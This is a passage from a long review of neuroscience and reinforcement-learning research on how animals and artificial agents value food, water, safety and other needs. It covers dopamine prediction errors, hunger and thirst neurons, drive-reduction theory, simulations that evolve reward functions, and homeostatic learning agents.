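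The comparison closest to food and water used blackcurrant juice and a mash of banana, chocolate and hazelnut. The monkey liked 0.9 ml of juice best and 1.5 g of mash next. Of 20 further neurons, 15 tracked the value of the five rewards, expressed in millilitres of juice. Across the neurons, value explained about 45 per cent of the variation in responses. This is good evidence for a common unit, but the signal may also carry something else.

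Two other experiments from Schultz's laboratory support the idea that the unit is subjective. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, 2014) used monkeys' choices between gambles to measure how much each extra drop of juice was worth to them. As the amount of juice increased, the worth of an extra drop first rose and then fell, and the dopamine responses followed this curve rather than the volume of juice. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task* (Hill, Hickman and colleagues, 2024), monkeys bid for juice. Their bids for the same amount varied from trial to trial, and the dopamine responses varied with the bids.

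### One average, different neurons

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), including Lak, reanalysed the recordings with food and juice one neuron at a time in *Reward Bases*. All 19 neurons they analysed were more active for more valuable rewards, but in 7 the effect of value also depended on whether the reward was food or juice. When they shuffled the food and juice labels 1,000 times, they never found as many as 7 such neurons. One neuron's activity fell below its resting rate when the monkey saw the picture for 1.5 g of mash, the monkey's second favourite reward. This response makes sense if the neuron mostly signals errors about liquid, because the mash provided less liquid than the average reward.

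These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Suppose neuron A responds to 1.5 times the error for food plus 0.5 times the error for juice, and neuron B has the same weights swapped.

| Error for food | Error for juice | Neuron A | Neuron B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The average of neurons A and B is a single error in a common unit, but the two neurons together also show which good was better or worse than expected. So whether the brain has one learning signal or several depends on which neurons reach each target. Regions learn from one number if they receive the average, but learn different things if they receive A and B in different proportions.

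This can work even if the projections are not neatly sorted. Millidge and colleagues simulated a network with random connections from dopamine neurons to the striatum, and it still learned separate values for food and juice. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* uses another model to reach a similar but more limited conclusion, that broad dopamine projections could in principle carry a list of errors. The division between dopamine neurons is clearer in insects. Millidge and colleagues cite experiments in which different dopamine neurons responded to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events.

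The reanalysis covers 19 neurons from one monkey, and their differences could have another explanation. In the "feature-specific" model, dopamine neurons receive information about different features of the situation, so their predictions differ. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* relates this model to mouse dopamine neurons that responded to visual features. Suppose a light and a tone precede a reward of 4. If one neuron's inputs predict 3 from the light and another's predict 1 from the tone, their errors are 1 and 3, although both neurons are responding to the same reward in the same unit. A neuron might likewise respond weakly to a picture of food because its inputs carry little information about that picture. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could deliver food and juice without warning. If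 the neurons differ only in their predictions, their responses should then reflect the same value for each reward, but if they have separate rewards for food and liquid, their responses should still differ.

### Errors about what a reward is

If dopamine signals only value, a mouse that expects food but finds equally good water should show no prediction error. Researchers at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse tested a similar case in rats by changing the flavour of a reward without changing how much the rats liked it. The institute's summary in *Hot off the Press* (2018) describes value errors as a special case of a more general error in predicting sensory events.

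In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (2019), Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues gave rats grape and tropical punch drinks. The rats could tell from an odour which of two wells held one or three drops. They responded faster for three drops than for one, but flavour did not affect their speed, and in a separate test they drank both flavours equally. The researchers recorded 30 neurons they identified as probably dopaminergic. These neurons fired less when expected drops failed to arrive and more when extra drops came, as the standard theory predicts. They also fired more when either flavour replaced the other.

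An individual neuron responded in much the same way to both changes of flavour. A single number could explain that result if it included a bonus for surprise or information. But a computer program trained on the pattern across all 30 neurons could identify the new flavour from as early as 175 milliseconds after a drop arrived. It succeeded only for drops that had changed flavour, and only in the first trials after the change, before the rats had come to expect the new flavour. The pattern therefore reflected an error in predicting flavour rather than the taste itself.

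The researchers combined recordings of the 30 neurons from seven rats, so no one has shown that a region of a single rat's brain receives this pattern or learns from it. Stalnaker and colleagues found a similar result in brain scans of 23 people who expected a sweet food odour and got an equally pleasant savoury one, or the reverse. A program identified the unexpected odour from midbrain activity about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, but the scans cannot show which neurons were responsible.

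In related experiments with chocolate and vanilla milk, dopamine neurons responded when the flavour changed, but orbitofrontal neurons did not signal this prediction error, according to *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors*. The orbitofrontal cortex may instead help to supply the prediction. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* reports that the dopamine responses depend on both the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but in different ways.

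An error signal about a reward's identity could help an animal whose needs change. If the animal knows that a path leads to water, it can value that path more when it becomes thirsty. This experiment shows that dopamine carries more than value, but because grape and tropical punch both relieve thirst, it doesn't show that dopamine carries separate signals for different bodily needs.

### Taste now, water ten minutes later

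Food and water affect the body in stages. Water touches the tongue within a second, reaches the gut soon after and dilutes the blood minutes later. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, followed individual dopamine neurons in mice through these stages. They gave thirsty mice water for five minutes, then took the bottle away. While the mice licked, 22 per cent of the neurons became active. A second wave of activity, involving 39 per cent of the neurons, came about ten minutes after the first lick, when the bottle was already gone.

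Several controls linked the second wave to rehydration. Salty water that dehydrates the body produced responses during licking but no second wave. Water infused into the stomach produced a second wave that began about 14 minutes after the infusion started and lasted about 30 minutes. Injecting water into the abdomen activated many of the neurons and injecting strong salt solution inhibited them, and these changes followed the concentration of the blood. Mannitol, a sugar alcohol that draws water out of cells, had the same effect as salt, so the neurons were tracking the blood's overall concentration rather than its sodium.

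When the researchers infused a liquid diet into the stomach, 10 per cent of dopamine neurons became active during the infusion and 13 per cent afterwards. A neuron's response to water did not predict its response to nutrients at the same stage. The taste of food or water released dopamine in many regions, including the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that is important for reward learning. Nutrients in the gut released it mainly in the basolateral amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe. Rehydration caused a prolonged release in the midbrain.

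To test whether the late signal is needed for learning, Grove and colleagues gave mice two flavoured drinks. Each lick of one sent water into the stomach, and each lick of the other sent the same amount of salt solution. After three daily sessions with each drink, the mice strongly preferred the flavour that had come with water. In another version, the researchers removed each drink after ten minutes. Silencing the dopamine neurons after the drink was gone prevented the mice from learning the preference, so the late activity was necessary for this learning.

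In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the body estimates the reward for a drink from its taste. A late dopamine signal could correct that estimate by teaching the animal which tastes lead to real relief. This signal may also explain why McFarland's thirsty birds never learned to peck a key for water delivered straight to the stomach. Animals may readily associate the body's response to water with a flavour but not with a key.

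Experiments in mice and people give this idea more support. In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025) trained mice by pairing one flavour with glucose delivered into the stomach and another with water. Normal mice's preference for the glucose flavour rose from 35 to 81 per cent. When the researchers silenced other mice's dopamine neurons during training, the preference rose only from 48 to 53 per cent. Silencing the neurons did not stop mice from learning to avoid a flavour that had made them ill, so the brain can learn about some effects of food without these neurons.

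In mice, nutrients began to release dopamine in the amygdala about 48 seconds after they entered the stomach. The release was concentrated at the front of the basolateral amygdala and was more than three times as strong on the left as on the right. Infusing nutrients into the stomach did not release dopamine in the two parts of the striatum that the researchers measured. The researchers then replaced the nutrients with light that released dopamine from nerve endings in the basolateral amygdala. Starting the light 20 seconds after the mice drank made them prefer the flavour of that drink, but they did not work for the light alone. Releasing dopamine in the nucleus accumbens encouraged eating and drinking but did not teach a flavour preference.

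This is stronger evidence against a single broadcast number than differences between recorded neurons are, because the signals have different causes, reach different brain areas and drive different learning. It does not rule out a common scale within each area. Taste-related dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, for example, might still reflect the value of both food and water on one scale.

Recording dopamine alone may miss part of how the brain evaluates an outcome. In *Ventral pallidum encodes relative reward value earlier and more robustly than nucleus accumbens*, Ottenheimer, Richard and Janak (2018) recorded from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives input from the nucleus accumbens. Rats drank sugar water or an equally caloric starch solution that they liked less. In the pallidum, 52 per cent of neurons responded differently to the two, against 24 per cent in the nucleus accumbens,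 and the difference appeared earlier. Pallidal neurons also fired more for sugar after a trial with starch, as expected if their firing depends on how a reward compares with recent ones.

### Hunger and thirst that can be switched on

The late dopamine signal follows the relief of a need, while other neurons respond to the need itself. AgRP neurons, in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, become active when the body is short of energy. Neurons in two nearby areas, the subfornical organ and the median preoptic nucleus, become active when the body is short of water. Researchers can make these neurons sensitive to light and then use light to trigger hunger or thirst in an animal that needs neither food nor water.

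In *Thirst-associated preoptic neurons encode an aversive motivational drive*, Allen, DeNardo and colleagues identified the preoptic neurons that are active in mice after 48 hours without water. When they activated these neurons with light in mice that had drunk their fill, the mice immediately began to drink, and stopped when the light went off. Mice also pressed a lever for water during stimulation, and pressed more when the stimulation was faster. Silencing the neurons made thirsty mice drink less.

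The mice avoided the part of a chamber where light activated these neurons. In another test, the stimulation was constant, and each press of a lever stopped it for 20 seconds. The mice learned to press the lever and kept pressing throughout the half-hour session. They received no water, so the pause in neural activity was itself rewarding. As Hull's theory predicts, the mice repeated an action that reduced a drive. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* found the same for neurons of the subfornical organ. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reports that mice also avoid the activation of AgRP neurons.

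When the mice drank normally, the activity of their preoptic neurons fell within about a minute. When they had to press a lever for each portion, it fell over many minutes, and more slowly still when each portion took six presses. An empty bottle had no effect. Allen and colleagues conclude that the neurons track total water intake. Their activity therefore resembles the water shortfall in the drive equation, although it falls well before most of the swallowed water has reached the blood.

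AgRP neurons are a harder case because they fall silent as soon as a hungry mouse detects food. If relief from their activity were the only reward, the sight of food would bring most of that relief and the mouse would have little reason to eat. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes experiments that stimulated these neurons only before food arrived. The mice later preferred the food that had followed the stimulation, and overate it. Because the unpleasant activity ended before they ate, its ending alone does not easily explain this preference. Hunger seems to leave behind a state that makes food more rewarding.

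Both effects could operate in one animal. Unpleasant hunger might make it leave a place without food, while the lingering effect makes food worth eating once it is available. If a mouse avoids artificial hunger in an empty chamber, that is evidence only for the first effect.

### Need as a volume control

When Grove and colleagues artificially activated thirst neurons in the subfornical organ of sated mice, the mice drank eagerly if they had water. Without water, the activation had only a subtle effect on dopamine neurons, but it made them respond much more strongly to a later infusion of water, as real dehydration does. AgRP neurons similarly strengthened the response to nutrients. The thirst neurons act at least partly through the lateral hypothalamus, which projects to the midbrain. Silencing a group of inhibitory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus before an infusion of water prevented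 the dopamine response.

Need therefore scales the signal that relief has come. This is close to what drive reduction predicts. If drive is the square of the shortfall, a unit of water reduces drive by 7 in an animal that is 4 units short and by 3 in one that is 2 units short. Multiplying the water by twice the shortfall would give 8 and 4. The two rules give nearly the same values for small sips and differ more for large drinks.

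Drive reduction also predicts that making a mouse thirsty produces a negative reward. Dehydrating a mouse with a salt injection does inhibit its dopamine neurons, but artificially activating its thirst neurons hardly affects them, even though mice will work to stop the activation. Either the brain can learn from unpleasant thirst without a large drop in dopamine, or artificial activation leaves out some of what happens in a dehydrated body.

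Experiments with sodium show that need affects dopamine responses to rewards and to their predictors differently. In 2016 Jackson Cone, Mitchell Roitman and colleagues measured dopamine in rats that received strong salt water in the mouth. A lack of sodium changed the response to the salt water at once, whatever the rats had experienced before. The response to a cue for salt water developed only if the rats had learned about the cue while they needed salt. Yet Robinson and Berridge's rats went straight to the salt lever the first time they needed salt. Behaviour may therefore change before the dopamine response to a cue does, although the two experiments used different procedures.

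Millidge and colleagues offer a simple way for learned values to change as soon as needs do. The animal keeps a separate forecast for each good and multiplies it by the current need:

value = hunger × forecast of food + thirst × forecast of water

Suppose one path predicts 4 units of food and another predicts 3 of water. With both needs at 1, the paths are worth 4 and 3. After a meal that lowers hunger to 0.2, they are worth 0.8 and 3, and the animal heads for the water without relearning. The rule also avoids a fault in Keramati and Gutkin's suggestion of scaling every habit by total drive, under which eating a meal also weakens the habit of going to the river. However, the rule values all future rewards at the current level of need, so an animal that expects ten drinks at the river would count the tenth as fully as the first.

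In a second version, need also multiplies the prediction errors, so a hungry animal learns about food faster. With a step size of 0.2, a first meal of 5 raises the forecast from 0 to 1 when hunger is 1, but only to 0.2 when hunger is 0.2. This would help explain why starlings prefer a food source they learned about while hungry. But need changes only the speed of learning, so both forecasts eventually reach 5, and the model predicts that the preference will fade with enough training.

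### Hunger in the circuits for parental care

Dopamine also contributes to the care of young. Blocking dopamine receptors in a mother rat's nucleus accumbens disrupts the active parts of care, retrieving and licking her pups, but leaves nursing intact. In 2023 Stephen Shea's laboratory reported a dopamine signal with the form of a reward prediction error in female mice retrieving pups. Pups can therefore affect the same kind of learning signal as food, although they meet none of the female's own bodily needs.

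That leaves open whether the dopamine signal measures pups and food pellets in the same unit. To find out, an experimenter would have to measure how much food a mother considers as good as access to a pup, then check whether the two produce equal dopamine responses. Both measurements would have to come from the same mother on the same day, because mothers' preferences change as the pups grow.

Hunger can also act on parental behaviour without such a comparison. In 2025 Jonny Kohl's group at the Francis Crick Institute reported that food deprivation can make virgin female mice, which are not normally aggressive towards pups, attack them. AgRP neurons inhibit neurons in the medial preoptic area, a region essential for parental care. How readily hunger triggers these attacks depends on the balance between the hormones progesterone and oestradiol, which changes over the reproductive cycle. The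 preoptic neurons respond to both hunger and these hormones.

One internal state seems to change how likely another behaviour is, much as a hormone stops a sea slug from eating its own eggs. This requires no calculation of how much food a pup is worth. The change can still be graded, and selection could have tuned it to the usual disadvantages of caring for young while hungry. The females in these experiments were not mothers, so the results do not show what a mother gives up for her own litter.

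### Conversion or gating

Hunger and thirst each have their own neurons, and each need increases the dopamine response to what relieves it. None of these experiments identified a single group of neurons whose activity rises with both needs, as the total in the drive equation would. The brain need not represent that total anywhere, because each need could scale its own reward, and the effects could combine in dopamine neurons that respond to both or later, when the animal chooses.

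A more direct test would be to switch on thirst in a hungry mouse and then put food into its stomach. If drive is the straight-line distance from the set points, thirst lowers the reward for the meal, so the dopamine response to the food should shrink. If each need scales only its own reward, the response should stay the same. The evidence that Yoshida and colleagues cite for competition between needs is behavioural, so it cannot show at what stage the needs interact. If the dopamine response stayed the same but the mouse ate less, that would show that thirst suppresses eating after the brain has computed the learning signal, or by a separate route.

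## Evolution in simulation: which internal rewards are selected

Recordings from a living mouse can show how its brain responds to food and water, but not which other reward functions its ancestors had or why those died out. Researchers can't rerun that history in animals, so they simulate it. They fill an artificial world with learners that find different things rewarding and see which reward functions last. Each learner adapts during its lifetime, while selection acts on the reward functions across generations.

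David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early version in 1991. Their simulated animals inherited a fixed network that rated how good a situation was, and a second network that chose actions and learned from rises and falls in that rating. Populations that both evolved and learned did better than populations that did only one. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) say this work is close to their own aims, but that it evolved secondary rewards and had no general theory behind it. Secondary rewards are signals that predict reward, like the sound of the fridge for the dog, and an animal would normally have to learn them.

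### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto supplied a theory by defining an optimal reward function. Their definition needs a learner, a list of candidate reward functions, a range of environments and a measure of fitness, F. The learner receives one candidate r, lives out its life in an environment picked at random, and produces a history h, which F scores as a whole. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average score:

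r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

The result is specific to one learner. A different learning algorithm or a longer life could make a different reward function optimal, even if the environments and the measure of fitness stayed the same.

The first experiment used food and water. The learner lives on a grid of 36 squares, and walls with gaps in them divide the grid into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners differ from world to world, so each learner has to find them. Eating relieves hunger for one step. After the learner drinks, thirst has a one in ten chance of returning on each later step. A thirsty learner cannot eat. Fitness is the number of steps without hunger in a life of 75,000 steps, so drinking does not raise it directly.

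Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The first row matters most because the learner is hungry almost all the time. On every hungry step, thirst lowers the reward by a further 0.04. A fitness-based reward cannot include this penalty, because it may distinguish only between hungry and not hungry. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness was highest when the penalty was in a narrow range around 0.04.

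The penalty for thirst determines how much a drink is worth to the learner relative to a meal. A drink lasts ten steps on average, so a learner that would otherwise stay thirsty avoids about 0.4 in penalties, before discounting. A meal raises the reward from −0.01 to 0.5 for one step, a gain of 0.51. A drink is therefore worth about four fifths of a meal to the learner, although drinking by itself counts for nothing in selection. If the penalty were ten times as large, a drink would be worth nearly eight meals. Some of the reward functions in the search made relief from thirst this attractive, and their learners rarely went thirsty but ate too little.

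A learner rewarded only for low hunger, like the squirrel, discovers the value of water only after it has drunk and gone back to the food. With a penalty for thirst, it learns something as soon as it drinks. Singh and colleagues think the small penalty for hunger helps too. The learner starts out expecting roughly zero from every action, so when it is hungry, the penalty makes whatever it tries turn out worse than expected, and it moves on to something untried. A reward that was positive for eating and zero otherwise did very badly.

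In another experiment, which Singh and colleagues describe more fully in a later paper, the food was in two closed boxes. The learner had to open a box and eat on the next step, or the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a reward of −0.05 for most steps on which the learner was hungry, but only −0.01 if it was hungry and a box was half open. Learners with this reward practised opening the boxes while they were empty, and ate at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Learners with a fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

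Changing the reward made the largest difference for a simulated bird looking for worms in three corridors. Whenever the bird ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor, where the bird could see it only on arrival. The bird planned its route with a model that treated food as likely to be where it had been before. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward function, the bird ate about 409. That function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not recently tried in the same place.

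The drive equation has no rule for weighing curiosity against food, but here a search over reward functions finds one. The weighting it finds depends on the bird's poor model, because a bird that remembered which corridors it had already checked would have less need for a novelty reward. The bird has to keep exploring all its life, so this reward cannot fade with experience. Reward shaping would therefore not have solved the problem, because its influence disappears with continued learning.

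These experiments all scored a life by counting meals or steps without hunger, which is the substitute for fitness that Borgstede criticised. The learners did not breed or compete, and the researchers found the rewards by testing candidates rather than by letting a population evolve.

### Rewards that survive births and deaths

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, removed the fitness score. Their agents are discs that push themselves around a flat, walled world and eat food by touching it. Energy changes at each step by a simple rule:

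change in energy = food eaten − 0.00002 × motor output − 0.001

An agent with a motor output of 50 uses 0.002 units of energy a step, so one item of food, worth 1 unit, lasts it 500 steps. At every step, the agent has a chance of giving birth and a chance of dying. Birth is more likely when its energy is high, and death is more likely when its energy is low or it is old. The newborn takes 40 per cent of its parent's energy.

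The newborn also inherits two reward weights, with small random changes. Its reward is

reward = food weight × food eaten + 0.01 × movement weight × motor output

An offspring does not inherit anything its parent learned. The network that controls its movements starts with random settings, so the offspring has to learn to forage from its own rewards before its energy runs out.

Kanagawa and Doya started with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero and could range from −10 to 10. They ran the simulation five times for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. Almost all the food weights became positive, and most rose above 4. High food weights were selected only through their effects on births and deaths.

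Movement uses energy, so the researchers expected its reward weight to become negative. It became slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two. The researchers suggest that a reward for moving helps newborn agents, which otherwise get no feedback until they bump into food. The same reward could make an experienced forager waste energy. Since the weights stay fixed for life, selection could not produce agents whose reward for moving changed with age.

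Selection shaped the weights only when food was hard enough to get. In a smaller world with the same food supply, agents lived for about 120,700 steps on average, compared with 6,300 in the standard one, and their food weights stayed close to zero. An agent there could survive without learning much. When the food moved from corner to corner, so that agents had to keep finding it, the movement weights were mostly negative in all five runs. When the researchers added a poorer food worth 0.2 units, its weight was less stable than the weight of ordinary food, so selection fixed the reward for ordinary food much more reliably than the relative reward for the two foods.

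### Fear, company and pitfalls

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) describes a second simulation, which added predators. Prey gain 1 unit of energy from each item of food, and predators gain 60 per cent of the energy of each prey they catch. Both lose energy by moving and by staying alive. Prey need about 20 to 30 units before they are likely to breed. Predators need 240 to 260, and typically get 6 to 10 from a catch.

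Each animal now inherits four weights:

reward = eating weight × items eaten + 0.01 × movement weight × motor output + 0.1 × prey weight × nearness of the closest prey + 0.1 × predator weight × nearness of the closest predator

Motor output here is a fraction of its maximum, and nearness runs from 0, when nothing is in range, to 1 on contact. In prey, a negative weight on predators acts as fear, and a positive weight on other prey acts as a liking for company. Suppose a prey animal has an eating weight of 10 and a predator weight of −20. A predator at a nearness of 0.5 then lowers its reward by 1 unit a step, so ten steps at that distance cancel out the reward from a meal.

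The researchers again ran the simulation five times, for 10.24 million steps each, starting with 150 prey and 10 predators. These runs produced 473 to 501 generations of prey and 47 to 59 of predators. In a separate control, they replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched one. The table shows the direction in which most of the prey's weights evolved, counting the agents in the pitfall world as prey.

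| | Eating | Movement | Others of its kind | The danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators, three runs | Positive | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
| Predators, two runs | Positive | Positive | Strongly positive | Positive |
| Pitfalls, five runs | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive |

Fear evolved in most prey in three of the five runs. In the other two, prey found the sight of predators rewarding, but they also found other prey strongly rewarding and may have relied on grouping for protection. The two strategies coexisted in one run, where the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps. One lived in larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The second, fearful lineage overtook the first between eight and nine million steps.

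When Kanagawa and Doya gave the predators larger mouths, which made hunting easier, the prey evolved more fear, a greater liking for company and lower reward weights for eating. Scarcer food instead made more of the prey averse to company, perhaps because neighbours compete for the same items. The prey are therefore born with a trade-off between food and danger that depends on how dangerous predators were to their ancestors.

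Predators with large mouths often evolved a negative weight for eating, which is harder to explain. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint keeps the prey from running out, and in one run greedy predators died out after the prey population collapsed. But restraint benefits the whole population, including any predator that does not practise it. Another possible explanation is that selection on this weight is weak, since a predator with a large mouth may catch enough prey without finding eating rewarding.

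Most surprisingly, agents in all five reported runs evolved to find the pitfalls attractive. Food accumulated around the pitfalls, probably because agents had eaten the food elsewhere, and a well-fed agent could survive three or four collisions. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear depends on predators that move, kill and multiply. However, their control changed all three properties at once, so it cannot show which of them matter.

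It also left out pain. An agent could be attracted or averse to the sight of a pitfall, but none of the four weights responded to the energy it lost when it hit one. With a pain signal, agents might have learned to collect the food nearby without touching the edge, and the weight for the sight of a pitfall might have ended up different.

Extinctions were also so frequent in the richest food condition that the researchers analysed 5 of 13 runs. The weights they report for that condition describe populations that survived, and may differ from those selection was producing in the other runs.

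### Births that nobody is rewarded for

Kanagawa and Doya's agents lose energy to their newborns and never receive a reward for giving birth. Offspring matter only because they carry the parent's weights into the next generation. A high food weight spreads because agents that seek food have more energy and therefore give birth more often. Barto described the same arrangement for the taste of fat.

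The agents also cannot choose to breed, because births happen at random times, and they cannot look after their young. These simulations therefore cannot show how large selection would make the reward for tending a brood relative to the reward for eating, which is the choice that reproductive value was meant to settle.

A designer can instead write fitness into the reward. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, do this so that learning alone can search for fitter behaviour. They argue that evolution aligns reward with fitness only slowly, and that the alignment weakens as evolving agents change the environment for one another. In their scheme, an agent receives a reward at every step for each living agent that shares its genes. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*,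 report that these agents learned to survive and reproduce in a world of competing teams.

Rosseau and colleagues propose giving an agent +1 for each birth and −1 for each death, multiplied by the share of its genes that the newborn or dead agent carries. If a genetically identical offspring were born on the same step that a relative with three quarters of the agent's genes died, the agent would receive 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. They plan to test this reward in a world where agents gather food and water, fight and decide when to reproduce.

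So far, Rosseau and colleagues have tested the principle in simpler games. Two players each decide whether to give up c of their own payoff to add b to the other's. A player's reward is its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes they share. Helping raises a player's reward when h × b is greater than c, so if c is 1 and b is 2, players should help anyone who shares more than half their genes. A network of 64 learners, each with a different set of genes, came to cooperate in this pattern. It matches Hamilton's rule, the biologist William Hamilton's condition for when helping relatives can evolve.

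The match gives some confidence in the learning algorithm but little information about evolution, because the reward already contains the rule. The designers chose these rewards, so selection did not have to find them. In a larger world, a reward for births and deaths could also be rare, and a limited learner can do very badly with a rare reward, as the simulated bird that was rewarded only for eating did.

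### Weights that follow a mother's experience

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) combines a reward for births with reward weights that change between generations. The simulated animals eat plants, mate by touching and share one learned set of behaviours. Bailey chose their first rewards by hand so that a population could persist: 1 for a birth, 0.3 for food, 0.3 for collecting a coin, −0.3 for being bitten and −1 for dying early. Coins have no use, and collecting them takes time and energy.

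Each animal inherits its weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much of each reward an animal should have collected by a given age. A mother who has earned more from coins than expected passes on a higher coin weight and a higher expectation, while one who has earned less passes on lower ones. The same happens with every other reward except pain, whose weight stays fixed. This resembles upbringing more than genetic mutation, since what a mother passes on depends on her own life.

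The rule by itself would make a taste for coins grow stronger over generations, because mothers who collect many coins have daughters who want more. Selection corrects this because animals that spend their time on coins have fewer offspring, so fewer animals inherit their weights.

Bailey tested the scheme by dropping more and more coins. With fixed behaviour, populations survived up to 30 coins every ten seconds and always collapsed at 50 or more. Animals that kept learning with fixed rewards lasted about 50% longer, then also died out, still collecting coins. When mothers could adjust the weights, the coin weight fell towards zero and the population survived more than 250 coins every ten seconds. The animals still picked up coins close by but no longer left food or mates to get them.

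In another test, the coins became "vitamins", which supplied energy and made reproduction more likely. Their weight rose from 0.3 to the maximum of 1, while the weight for food fell. When the coins were poisonous, their weight dropped almost to zero and the weight for food rose. The relative weights of coins and food thus followed their effects on the animals, without Bailey resetting them.

The method did not always save the population. When the animals' bodies could also evolve, the population grew under the slower increase in coins but collapsed under the faster one. The main comparison used only a few runs, so it is hard to know how often each outcome would occur. Bailey also supplied the initial rewards for eating and births, so his experiments show how selection and experience can revise a working set of rewards, which is easier than finding one.

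### Selection for rewards that can be learned

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (Google DeepMind, November 2026) evolve reward functions as short computer programs, in a setup without food, births or deaths. One language model chooses what kind of reward to try next based on the current population, and another writes the code. A new learner then trains on each new reward.

A reward survives if the learner trained on it scores higher on it than every other learner in the population, and higher than random behaviour. This favours rewards that are learnable and require a distinct skill, whether or not that skill is useful. In a simulated running animal, for example, one surviving reward produced a steady backward gallop. In a card world with no set task, later rewards required patterns of evenly spaced or prime numbers.

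Across four environments, Bolouri and colleagues found that the full system's final behaviours were 1.8 times as diverse as those of a version without the planning model, and 2.5 times as diverse as those of a version that wrote each reward independently. They measured diversity by how differently the learners scored on one another's rewards. To test whether the skills could be reused, they took 15 learners from the card world and trained a controller to switch between them on ten tasks that had not been used in their evolution. After 10,000 practice games, the controller beat learners trained from scratch for 20,000 games about 62 per cent of the time.

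The system needs its planner partly because the survival rule can reduce variety. In one run, a learner trained on an arithmetic reward did better on several other rewards than the learners trained on them, so those rewards disappeared and the planner later proposed new ones. Variety also depended on the language model, and the strongest of the three tested produced by far the most. The variety therefore comes partly from the language model's existing knowledge of interesting behaviour, a source of candidates that natural selection lacks.

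### What the designer decides before selection starts

Simulated evolution can select only among the rewards that the simulation allows. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, food has the same weight in the reward whether an agent is starving or full, so a reward based on drive reduction could not have evolved. The agents can still sense their energy and learn to act differently when it is low. In Singh and colleagues' grid, reward does depend on hunger and thirst, but each is either present or absent. The search could therefore set the value of a drink relative to a meal, but it could not test whether the tenth sip should be worth less than the first.

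The physics matters just as much. Kanagawa and Doya set the agents' energy use so that their first population would not die out. When they doubled the energy used for movement, all ten test runs ended in extinction within about a million steps. When they doubled the energy used at rest, nine of ten did. A reward weight on movement that lets agents survive in the standard world might be fatal in a slightly harsher one. Their agents have a single store of energy, so evolution in this simulation could not set the value of food relative to water.

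Reward may become less important over many generations. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that learning from reward first finds useful behaviour, and that mutations then let other information influence learning directly. If the extra information helps, selection keeps it, and the species depends less on explicit reward. A fixed list of reward weights does not allow this change.

None of these simulations tests whether selection favours one reward number over several. Their designers gave every learner a single number, so evolution changes only the weights in the sum that produces it. To test this, a researcher could simulate a world in which animals need both food and water, and let a gene determine whether the two feed one learning signal or two. If the single signal took over from a mixed starting population in both harsh and mild worlds, that would be evidence that selection favours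 it.

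## Artificial learners with several needs: one summed reward or several

Engineers can build one learner with a single reward signal and another with a separate signal for each need, then put both in the same environment. Comparing them shows how fast each one learns and where it makes mistakes, but not which design an animal has. Engineers can also let a learner reset its own needs without eating or drinking, which few animals can do.

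### An agent that senses what it lacks

In Keramati and Gutkin's original theory, the body's internal state changes only when the animal acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an animal could reach its set point once and then do nothing. They built an agent whose reserves run down continuously, so it has to keep replenishing them.

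The agent lives in a closed, flat room with four resources, each in a fixed place and in unlimited supply. It can walk, run, turn, sleep, and consume a resource when it is close enough. Moving causes muscle fatigue, and going without sleep causes a separate sleep fatigue. Past one level of muscle fatigue the agent cannot run, and past a higher level it cannot walk either. After too long without sleep, it can only sleep.

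The agent senses how far each internal quantity is from its set point, but not the quantity or the set point itself. It also senses its position and heading. Its reward at each instant is the rate at which its drive is falling, so the reward is negative when the drive rises. Laurencon and colleagues prove that Keramati and Gutkin's link between collecting reward and staying near the set point still holds in continuous time.

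Two neural networks learn from the agent's experience. One predicts how the agent's body and position will change after each action, and the other estimates the agent's future drive. The agent usually takes the action with the lowest predicted drive, but sometimes acts at random to explore. The drive formula is built in, but the agent must learn that running is tiring and where each resource is.

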